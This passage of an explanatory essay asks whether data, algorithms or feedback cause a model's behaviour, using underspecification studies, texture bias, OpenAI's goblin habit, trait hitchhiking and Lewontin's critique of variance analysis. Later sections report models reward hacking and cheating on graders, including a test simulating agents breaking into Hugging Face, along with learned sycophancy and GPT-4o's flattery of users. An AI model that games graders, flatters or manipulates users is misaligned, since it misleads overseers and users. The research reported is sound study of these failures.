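Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this general problem *underspecification*, in which one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. BERT's 100 copies shared their pretraining, so they cannot show how much chance matters in pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining itself, with ten runs for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all on the same 300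 billion tokens of English text. The seed changed the starting parameters and the way the text was shuffled into batches.

Average scores on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed. The individual answers did. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

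A kappa of 1 means two models always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree by chance on 25% of questions, so a kappa of 0.5 would mean agreeing on about 62%.

The models could have disagreed without having learned different rules, because two small models that get the same half of the questions right and answer the rest at random will also disagree often. The studied models' internal representations of grammar and meaning were similar across seeds, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from such random answers. Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, did go noticeably wrong, and in both the loss had jumped suddenly during training.

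### Optimisers

Unlike seeds, optimisers are chosen deliberately, usually for speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice also affects what kind of model training produces. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimisers can end at different ones. If the loss were shaped like a bowl, every sensible optimiser would end at the same lowest point and only the time taken would differ.

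Most optimisers follow a version of the same update:

new parameters = old parameters − η*Pg*

The gradient *g* gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased, and η is the learning rate. The matrix *P*, called a preconditioner, adjusts the step. Plain gradient descent leaves *P* out. The optimiser Adam uses it to give each parameter its own step size. The optimiser Shampoo also accounts for how changing one parameter affects the gradient for others, and Pascanu and colleagues expected this to prevent wasted movement that disturbs what the network has already learned.

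The researchers tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one test, a network learned 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, without returning to earlier digits. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. After training with Shampoo, it still recognised some of the earlier digits. In a related test, they started all the optimisers from the same parameters and repeated the comparison with ten seeds. The networks trained with Shampoo again forgot least, and they represented what they had learned in fewer dimensions.

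So the same examples in the same order produced different behaviour under different optimisers. But the networks were tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues call their examples "more akin to thought experiments". They also concede that changing a network's architecture can sometimes have the same effect as changing its optimiser. In their second example, *P* makes small parameters hard to move, so many stay near zero. An earlier method, Power-propagation, gets the same result by changing how the network represents its parameters. An investigator who attributes such a result to the optimiser could just as accurately attribute it to an equivalent architecture.

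### Where texture bias comes from

The experiments on texture bias compared several possible causes. Geirhos and colleagues had shown convolutional networks pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "knife", while networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to answer "elephant". The architecture was an obvious possible cause, because these networks build their answers from small patches of an image.

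In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether convolutional networks have difficulty learning shape. They trained two networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter, to identify either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). Both networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture. The architecture therefore did not prevent a network from using shape, and something about training on ImageNet had to be discouraging it.

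They then varied the architecture, the objective and the augmentation, which alters training pictures at random so that the network never receives the same one twice. They scored each network by its *shape bias*, the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. Four architectures with the standard augmentation scored between 11.2% and 28.2%. Changing the objective raised the score slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others, but every combination still favoured texture.

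Augmentation had a larger effect. The standard method trains on a random crop of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it, so a crop of an elephant may show its skin but not its outline. Hermann and colleagues used larger crops and added distortions like those caused by changes in light and focus. The table gives their results for one architecture, ResNet-50, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

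| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| With blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| With random noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| With cuttings of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| With distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| With three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the data matter most, but their result does not show that the algorithm plays no part. Augmentation is partly data and partly algorithm, because it changes the pictures but is part of the training program. The last 7 points came from longer training on the same kinds of picture. The comparison also depends on which alternatives the researchers tried, and a more unusual architecture might have made a bigger difference.

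Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute even the existence of the bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object to forcing a network to choose between conflicting cues, so they removed shape, texture or colour from pictures and measured how much each network depended on what was missing. By this measure, convolutional networks mostly use local shape, the outlines of small parts of an object. Both findings could be true, since a network may rely on small outlines in ordinary photographs and still follow texture when the two conflict.

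Burgert and colleagues found evidence for both views. Newer architectures or training methods greatly reduced the dependence on local shape, which supports the algorithm view. But models for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture, as the data view would predict. ModelDiff compares two learning algorithms by the training examples they rely on, to find differences that may not show up in overall accuracy.

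### When a new objective needs new data

Changing the objective while holding the data fixed is often hard. In El Mhamdi's example, squared error and absolute error could use exactly the same faces, but many objectives need different examples, or the same examples in a different form. Hermann and colleagues tested one objective in which the network predicts how far a picture has been rotated, so the training program has to rotate the pictures. Another objective came with its own heavy augmentation, so they trained an ordinary network with the same augmentation as a control.

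*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) shows the difficulty. Yang, Yu and colleagues taught 102 adults an artificial language while scanning their brains, and trained small transformers on the same language. One model learned to predict the next word, and another was trained on correct labels to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. The paper calls these labels feedback, but by the definitions above they are data, because they did not depend on anything the model had written. The two models had the same architecture except for the part that produced the output.

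The researchers measured the distances between each model's internal representations of different sentences, then correlated these distances across models. Two models with the same objective but different random seeds correlated at between 0.71 and 0.78. Models with different objectives correlated at only about 0.08, so chance cannot explain the difference between them.

The result cannot be attributed to the objective alone either. The prediction model received only grammatical sentences, because a model trained to predict ungrammatical ones would learn to write them, while the judging model needed both kinds. Yang and colleagues say that their comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the objective from that of other differences in training.

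They checked whether the number of sentences mattered by correcting the 144 ungrammatical sentences and training another prediction model on all 288. Its match with the brain scans followed the same pattern as before, so quantity does not explain that pattern. The absence of errors in the sentences could still have made the difference. Testing this would require training models for both objectives on the same mixture of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A model that learned both tasks at once did receive the mixture, and its representations were closer to the judging model's than to the prediction model's. This is consistent with the sentences having mattered, but it could also mean that judging grammar had a stronger effect on the model than predicting words.

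### Larger models and more varied data

Betker's claim was about models with enough parameters and training time, but most of the networks in these experiments were small. So a defender of the data view could argue that differences between algorithms shrink as models grow and their data become more varied.

More varied data removes some ambiguity. A training set with many pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer would penalise a model for counting words, and training on distorted pictures made ResNet-50 rely more on shape. But added examples can only distinguish between rules that give different answers on them. People also keep finding new uses for chatbots, and the data may again fit several rules for those uses.

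A larger model can usually reach a lower loss, but a lower loss does not determine which of several equally well-fitting rules the model learns. The evidence on whether larger models nevertheless learn the same rule more consistently is limited and mixed. In *PolyPythias*, average scores were stable at every size, which supports the objection, but the only two runs that stood out were among the largest models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After correcting for the limited number of test questions, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. Fine-tuning BERT-Large is known to be unstable, so the larger variation may come more from failed runs than from successful models with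 different habits. Still, the result shows that a larger model is not automatically more consistent.

Better evidence is lacking mainly because training runs are expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they could not afford to repeat larger runs so many times. They mention a team that trained ten language models of 7 billion parameters with different seeds but has not released the intermediate checkpoints. The shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues is more recent and covers choices other than the seed, but the reward may explain why the charter mattered less after reinforcement learning.

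Pascanu and colleagues consider a stronger form of the objection, that engineers should leave out inductive biases altogether and let a model discover everything from data. They reply that this is unrealistic because every architecture and optimiser has biases, whether or not anyone chose them. The example of the doctor and the lawyer supports their reply, since a program that has learned only from the other two pairs must still answer yes or no. Pascanu and colleagues also predict that more data alone will not produce models that find exact procedures, such as a method of addition that works for numbers of any length. Their experiments with handwritten digits do not test that prediction.

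## The view that feedback is responsible

In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and at that stage they did not look especially alarming.

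OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a months-long rise in a model's mentions of goblins to a reward that the company had used in training to encourage something else. If that is right, scoring a model's answers can give it a conspicuous habit that nobody wanted or set out to reward.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions in early 2026, and this time OpenAI broke them down by personality. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", added a hidden instruction telling the model to be an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions. An average Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average answer with any other setting.

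This correlation could have arisen without any reward. The instruction asks for playful language, which OpenAI accepts as part of the explanation, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. But the concentration did count against the model having picked up a fashion from the internet, since such a fashion should have shown up more evenly across personalities.

OpenAI then examined the rewards. During reinforcement learning a model writes several answers to the same task, so the company could compare the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, compared with the roughly half expected if the reward had no preference either way. Comparing answers within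 a task keeps differences between tasks from skewing the result, but the creature answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI does not report testing this, which an engineer could do by replacing only the word "goblin" with "bug" in a finished answer and scoring it again.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet a third of the mentions of goblins came from other conversations. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI measured how often the model used the words at different points in training, both with and without the instruction. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instruction started much lower. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so an adjustment made for Nerdy prompts can easily affect the rest. But some other change in training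 that encouraged mentions of creatures everywhere would have produced the same parallel rise, so this evidence is also correlational.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next when old answers were reused in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with suspiciously many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Rewarding a playful answer that happened to contain a goblin could make goblins more common in later answers. Once some of those answers entered the fine-tuning data, the model learned the word directly from examples.

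OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Retiring it changed only the model's input, so the fall confirms that the Nerdy option triggered many of the mentions but doesn't show where the tendency came from. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered out examples with creature words. Making both changes together was a reasonable way to get rid of goblins, but it would not show how much each change had contributed.

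GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and engineers had to add an instruction against them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So by then the habit did not depend on the Nerdy instruction. GPT-5.5 may have learned it from the reward or from the example answers. If it learned the habit from the examples, the immediate cause was training data, and those data contained goblins because of feedback on earlier answers.

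The decisive experiment would be to repeat the later stages of training from a checkpoint before the Nerdy training, without that reward. OpenAI describes no such run. Its explanation is still probably right, because it is hard to think of another that accounts for why most of the goblins appeared where the reward applied and why they gradually appeared elsewhere.

### Changing only the reward

Researchers who study how children learn to talk have run this kind of experiment on a small scale. Parents rarely correct a toddler's grammar, but they react to what the toddler says in other ways. Nobody can ethically withhold one kind of reaction from a child for years to measure its effect, so Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used language models in place of children. They pretrained small transformers on transcripts of adults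 talking to children, leaving out the children's own speech. They then trained reward models to predict how an adult would react to something a child had said. Finally, they used these reward models to train copies of the pretrained transformers by reinforcement learning.

The table gives the estimated change in the probability that a sentence written by the model is grammatical, compared with the same model before reinforcement learning.

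| What the reward favoured | Pretrained on 1 million words | Pretrained on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences whose structure adults reuse in their reply | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Sentences adults acknowledge and don't ask the child to clarify | +3.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Sentences adults answer warmly | −3.8 points | −3.1 points |
| Sentences adults answer on the same topic | −9.2 points | −6.1 points |

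Any row differs from the starting model in both learning algorithm and feedback, because the starting model had no reinforcement learning. Comparing one row with another comes much closer to changing only the feedback. With a million words of pretraining, the best and worst rewards differ by 16.9 points. Liu and colleagues repeated everything with three seeds each for pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating sentences, so luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

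The reward for staying on topic had the opposite effect to what the researchers predicted. They had expected adults to stay on topic when a child's sentence was clear, which should favour good grammar. But adults also stay on topic when they rephrase a faulty sentence, so the reward may have encouraged the faults. The reward for warmth made the models write longer sentences, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

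The gains were also narrower than they appear in the table. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved performance on this test, although an artificial reward that directly penalised errors did. Feedback clearly changed what the models wrote, but it did not give them grammatical knowledge that carried over to the test sentences. The models had only two layers and a single type of architecture, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much feedback would change a commercial chatbot.

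### The mathematics of an accidental reward

Animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change another. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the mathematics of natural selection to describe the same effect in language models. They call it *trait hitchhiking* when training changes how common a trait is without the reward explicitly targeting it.

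Suppose each output has a trait score *s*, which is 1 if it contains a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level *T* is the average score over everything the model might write, weighted by probability. A training step changes these probabilities. For each output, let *w* be its new probability divided by its old one. The average of *w*, weighted by the old probabilities, is always 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step.

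The new level of the trait is the average of *w* times the new score. Writing Δ*s* for any change in an output's score, and E for an average under the old probabilities,

Δ*T* = E[*w*(*s* + Δ*s*)] − E[*s*]

Δ*T* = (E[*ws*] − E[*s*]) + E[*w*Δ*s*]

Because E[*w*] = 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of *w* and *s*, and so

Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E[*w*Δ*s*]

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. The first term, *selection*, is positive when outputs with the trait gain more probability than the average output. The second, *transmission*, measures how the score of a given output changes. It is zero for goblins, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside a network, since training may change how the network represents the same text.

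For example, suppose 10% of a model's outputs contain a goblin, and a training step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. Goblins then appear in 15% of outputs. The share of other outputs falls from 90% to 85%, so their average *w* is about 0.94. The covariance is E[*ws*] − E[*w*]E[*s*] = 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, which equals the rise of five percentage points.

Real training takes many smaller steps, and their effects multiply. If one output in a thousand contains a goblin and each step makes such outputs 10% more likely, fifty steps raise the rate to about 12%, though no single step would look alarming. A reward that only slightly favours a rare word can therefore produce something like OpenAI's goblins if the preference persists and training lasts long enough.

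Reward does not appear in the equation, and adding it requires an assumption about the algorithm. In a simple case, each output gains probability in proportion to how far its reward *r* exceeds the average, so that *w* = 1 + η(*r* − average *r*), where η is the step size. The selection term then becomes η Cov(*r*, *s*). The trait spreads if it tends to occur in outputs with high rewards, whether or not it contributed to those rewards.

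Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated learner choosing among 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. Every answer had a hidden quality, and only that quality affected its chance of a reward. The researchers then attached a trait to some answers. With the same reward rule, the trait spread during training when they made it more common among good answers and declined when they made it more common among bad ones.

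The Price equation holds for any change in probabilities, including one caused by supervised fine-tuning or a programming error. It follows from the definitions of *T* and *w*, so no experiment could refute it. An investigator who finds that a trait's rise matches the covariance still has to find out why outputs with the trait became more likely. The reward influences *w*, but so do the learning rate, any penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the way parameters shared between tasks carry a change from one task to another.

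### Learning to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues then tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They asked it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, and added a hint that another person had suggested one of the four options. They rewarded the model for correct answers and gave nothing extra for agreeing with the hint. In different versions, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control version had no hints. Each version had three runs of 100 training steps, and at each step the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

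To measure *sycophancy*, here meaning a tendency to go along with the hint, they used another 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score was how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that answer when the hint suggested a different one. A model that chose option B 90% of the time after a hint for B, and 5% of the time after a hint for C, would score 0.85.

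Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint versions, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. In every version, the Price estimates summed over training differed from the measured changes by less than 0.033 on average. Since the equation must hold for this trait, the close match mainly shows that the estimates were accurate despite the limited sample of answers.

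The outcomes differed because, with four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, while one that is right 50% of the time is twice as good. Copying the hint was probably easier for such a small model to learn than reliable arithmetic, and it earned rewards during training. In the test, every hint was wrong, so copying produced wrong answers.

This result supports the feedback view less than it first seems to. The researchers kept the reward rule the same in every version and changed how often the hints in the prompts were right. Prompts are training data, so this retraining experiment measures an effect of the data. The reward is still necessary to the explanation, because without it the accuracy of the hints would not have affected which answers training favoured. An engineer could have prevented the sycophancy by fixing the hints or by changing the reward.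 Soubki and colleagues suggest changing the reward by subtracting a penalty proportional to the unwanted trait.

It is also debatable whether sycophancy hitchhiked here in the way that floppy ears did. Copying good hints produced correct answers, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. The definition covers both because it requires only that the reward did not explicitly target the trait. The distinction matters when repairing a model, because a trait that increases reward will tend to come back while the same tasks remain in training.

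Swapping the word "goblin" into and out of finished answers would show whether OpenAI's reward favoured the word itself or something else that went with it. Malte Andersson ran a similar test on long-tailed widowbirds in 1982. The males grow tail feathers about half a metre long, and females might prefer such males for their tails or for something else that goes with them. Andersson cut some males' tails short and glued the trimmings onto others. The males with artificially long tails had more success in mating, so the females were responding to the tails themselves.

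In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 features (patterns in the network's internal activity) in a model with about two billion parameters while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. They measured the features at the twelfth layer and trained only the later layers, so a given text always produced the same activity there and the transmission term stayed at zero. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five training steps, but accuracy kept improving after that. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore predicted the direction of its change fairly well, but not the course of that change. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for past changes but does not forecast future ones.

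An investigator who knows that a trait spread by selection will next want to know what selected for it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for finding out. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes and measures the separate training pressures behind a change in a trait. The researchers report that experiments across several models and reinforcement learning methods confirmed it. They hope that measurements will give people common ground in a debate that has so far relied on qualitative arguments, and that developers will then be able to remove the pressure that makes a bad trait more common.

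In the goblin case, the pressures might include the Nerdy reward, some other reward for lively answers, and the reuse of old answers in fine-tuning. If engineers knew how much each contributed, they would know which to remove first. But even a perfect account of one training run would not let them fully predict another. If two rewards both favour goblins and engineers remove one, the other may bring the goblins back, just as the second assassin would have shot the dictator if the first had not fired.

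### How far a rewarded habit spreads

The goblins appeared outside the condition in which they were rewarded. The cheating that Qi and colleagues induced in their version of Claude reportedly spread much less, appearing mainly where the model could see a grader. The researchers had deliberately gathered the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model cheated on tests including one that simulated the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. But on tests that did not involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model.

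The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist has proposed a distinction that would explain both results. Some habits, such as mentioning goblins, are like reflexes, in that the model produces them without planning. Another example is a chatbot that keeps teasing what is coming next even after the user has repeatedly told it to stop. Other behaviour, such as breaking into a grader, depends on working out which actions will achieve a goal. On this theory, reflexes spread from training to ordinary use, while elaborate cheating appears only where it would help achieve a goal.

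John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a slightly different distinction, based on how tasks are graded. He thinks a model can hack an automatic checker but can only flatter or subtly manipulate a grader that applies looser criteria. Human users resemble the second kind of grader, so a model may flatter or manipulate them too. The Nerdy reward presumably also used looser criteria, since no simple program can check whether an answer is playful.

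A simpler explanation may be that habits spread further between similar situations. A conversation with the Nerdy instruction is very like one without it, while a flawed coding test is not much like a request for advice. The two cases involve different companies, models and rewards, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers could test the explanations by rewarding a verbal tic and a planned form of cheating in the same model, on the same tasks, and measuring how far each spread.

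OpenAI has also deliberately tried to spread good conduct. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the company's researchers added a small number of realistic scenarios to a model's usual reinforcement learning, with rewards for qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's wellbeing. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks than a model trained with the same amount of computing. Training on health scenarios alone improved results on tests of deception and of *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). Training without any health or science scenarios still improved results on health.

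These improvements are much broader than the verbal tics in the goblin story. The Decoder reports that the model also held up better against hostile prompts and against later fine-tuning designed to undo its good behaviour. But the researchers introduced new scenarios along with the new rewards, and the scenarios are data. Separating their effects would require training a model on the same scenarios with a reward for something unrelated, such as brevity.

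### Users' ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that caused it to flatter users excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In early May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed that the new reward had weakened the influence of its main one, which had been limiting flattery.

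This explanation fits the Price equation well. Training could make the model more flattering if flattering answers won slightly more thumbs-up than frank ones, even if no user asked for flattery. But OpenAI presented the explanation only as an early assessment, and said that several changes in the update had looked beneficial separately but might have caused the trouble in combination. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so it could not show which of them were responsible. OpenAI had also tried the new model on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence that the model was sound, because training had just pushed it towards answers that users approve of.

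### Police patrols and self-fulfilling data

The Nerdy reward acted on a model during its training. Feedback can also reach a system through the world it operates in, as when police use a program to decide where to patrol. Officers record the crimes they find, and the program learns from those records. The records look like ordinary data, but they are also feedback, because they depend on where the program sent the officers.

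Ensign and colleagues modelled this loop in 2018 with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose there are two districts, one red and one blue. Each day someone draws a ball, sends a patrol to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officers find a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When the red share of the balls is *p*, and a patrol finds a crime with probability *a* in the red district and *b* in the blue one, the odds that the next new ball is red are

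*pa* : (1 − *p*)*b*

If crime is equally common in both districts, *a* and *b* cancel out, and the odds depend only on the balls already in the urn. An urn that starts with 80 red and 20 blue balls, perhaps because police used to patrol the red district more heavily, will on average keep sending 80% of patrols to the red district, and nothing in the records will correct this. If a patrol finds a crime 11% of the time in the red district and 10% of the time in the blue one, that small difference is enough to make the red district's share of patrols eventually approach 100%.

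The remedy Ensign and colleagues propose is to ignore some of the discoveries. A crime found in the red district adds a ball only with a probability equal to the blue share, and the reverse holds for the blue district. New red and blue balls then arrive in the ratio

*p*(1 − *p*)*a* : (1 − *p*)*pb* = *a* : *b*

so the urn settles at the true ratio of the crime rates. In the example, the red district ends up with about 52% of patrols instead of nearly all of them. Crimes that residents report themselves also help, since they don't depend on where officers happen to be, but in this model they weaken the runaway effect without eliminating it. Actual police departments have more than two districts and more sources of information, so the urn shows how such a loop can arise and not how strong it is in any particular city. Recommender systems, which outsiders can audit by varying their inputs, have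 a similar loop because they learn from clicks on items they chose to show.

Perdomo and colleagues gave the general theory in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let *D*(θ) stand for the outcomes that occur when a model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ be the loss. A model θ\* is *performatively stable* if

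θ\* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with outcomes *z* drawn from *D*(θ\*)

In words, the bank puts θ\* to use, collects the outcomes, retrains on them, and gets θ\* back.

Suppose that 4% of customers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and that each percentage point in the predicted rate adds half a point to the actual rate. If the bank predicts 4%, 6% will default. If it retrains and predicts 6%, 7% will default. Retraining again will bring the rate to 7.5%, and so on towards 8%. At 8% the prediction matches the outcome, because 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, so further retraining changes nothing.

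Retraining settles in this way only if people do not react too strongly. If every extra point in the prediction added 1.2 points to the defaults, each round would push the prediction higher. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point when ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change. For the bank, with squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

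At the stable point, half of the defaults would not have happened if the bank had expected none. Retraining the model on the bank's records would not reveal this, because the model predicts that 8% of customers will default, 8% do, and new data keep matching the prediction. The records therefore look like good evidence for the view that the training data are responsible. To detect the effect of the feedback, the bank would have to change it, for instance by offering some customers, chosen at random, the interest rate it would charge if it expected no defaults, and comparing their default rate with that of the other customers.

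## The view that the causes cannot be separated

The bank's default rate of 8% is the sum of the four percentage points that would have occurred anyway and the four that its prediction added. On the fourth view, the causes of a machine's behaviour seldom add up like this. The effect of a body of text may depend on the reward that comes after it, and then nobody can say how much of the behaviour each one produced, however good the measurements are.

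The best-known argument for this position comes from genetics. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen claimed that the difference in average IQ between white and black Americans was largely genetic. He relied on the *heritability* of IQ, the fraction of the variation in a population that a statistical model associates with genes. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) describes how the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin first criticized this inference and then, in 1974, the general practice of inferring causes from such models.

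### Lewontin's argument

Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, counting the bricks each has laid measures their contributions. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say that a man owes so many inches of his height to his genes and so many to his environment.

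Statisticians avoid the problem by asking about differences between people instead. The *analysis of variance* splits each person's deviation from the average:

*Y* − *m* = (*G* − *m*) + (*E* − *m*) + *GE* + *e*

*Y* is the person's height and *m* is the population average. *G* is the average for everyone with the same genes, and *E* is the average for everyone in the same environment. *GE* is the interaction, the part of the deviation from *m* that people with the same genes and environment share but that the first two terms don't account for. *e* is whatever is left over. Heritability is the variance of the genetic term divided by the total variance.

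Like the Price equation, this one balances by definition, so it holds for every population. But *G* and *E* are averages over the people in the population, and they change when the mixture of people changes. A gene may account for little of the variation in height because it has little effect on height, or because nearly everyone carries the same version of it. The result is the same in both cases. Lewontin called the analysis *local* because it describes one population in one range of environments and doesn't predict what would happen outside them.

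For this reason a trait with a heritability of 100% can still be easy to change. Lewontin pointed to inborn errors of metabolism, genetic disorders that doctors can sometimes treat with just a special diet. In an earlier paper he had also shown that differences within two populations could be entirely genetic while the difference between their averages was entirely environmental. Similarly, suppose one company rewards its chatbots for warmth and another for brevity, and each trains ten chatbots, one on each of the same ten bodies of text. Differences among one company's chatbots come from the text, but the difference between the companies' averages comes from the reward.

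Heritability also includes effects that pass through other people. Lewontin imagined employers who discriminate by skin colour. Genes affect skin colour, skin colour affects hiring, and hiring affects income, so an analysis of variance would show that economic success is heritable. Training can have similar indirect effects. New pretraining text can change the ratings a model receives, which in turn change its behaviour. Someone comparing the two datasets would attribute the change to the data, although different instructions to the raters might have prevented it.

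Lewontin concluded that geneticists should stop looking for better ways to estimate "useless quantities", but many continued. When a journal reprinted his paper in 2006, the sociologist Jeremy Freese wrote in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* that Lewontin's correct observations were still under-appreciated.

### Norms of reaction

Lewontin wanted biologists to study the *norm of reaction*, a record of how each genetic type turns out in each environment. Biologists usually draw it as a graph, with the environment along the bottom, the trait up the side and one curve for each type.

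He plotted one for fruit flies from data that Dobzhansky and Spassky had published in 1944 on how well larvae of different strains survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few strains did badly at every temperature. Most of the other curves had different slopes, and many crossed, so the strain that did best at one temperature was often not the best at another.

An analysis of variance is particularly misleading when curves cross. Suppose one strain survives better in the cold and another survives better in the heat, by the same margin. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis will show a strong effect of genes and hardly any interaction. Over the whole range of temperatures, neither strain is better on average and the interaction is large.

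An investigator can apply this to machines by putting the datasets along the horizontal axis and drawing one curve for each algorithm. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, the curve from no charter documents to charter documents is steep for training on example answers and much flatter for reinforcement learning. The kind of model can also matter, since even random rewards have improved the scores of one model family but not others. Datasets, unlike temperatures, have no natural order, so the shape of a curve is meaningful only when the investigator varies a single quantity, such as the percentage of texts about ships.

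Lewontin accepted that an analysis of variance describes causes in one case, when the curves are parallel and the effects are therefore *additive*. A change of type then makes the same difference in every environment, so the make-up of the population does not matter.

Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question has an answer because Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add. A physicist can calculate either force without knowing the other or comparing the particle with other particles. By contrast, no known law gives the number of percentage points that a dataset adds to a model's rate of flattery regardless of the algorithm and the reward. Without such a law, an investigator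 who wants to know each cause's share has to compare systems, and the answer may depend on which systems are compared.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose engineers add new text and a new reward to a chatbot's training, then measure how often it flatters users.

| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 2% | 6% |
| New data | 4% | 40% |

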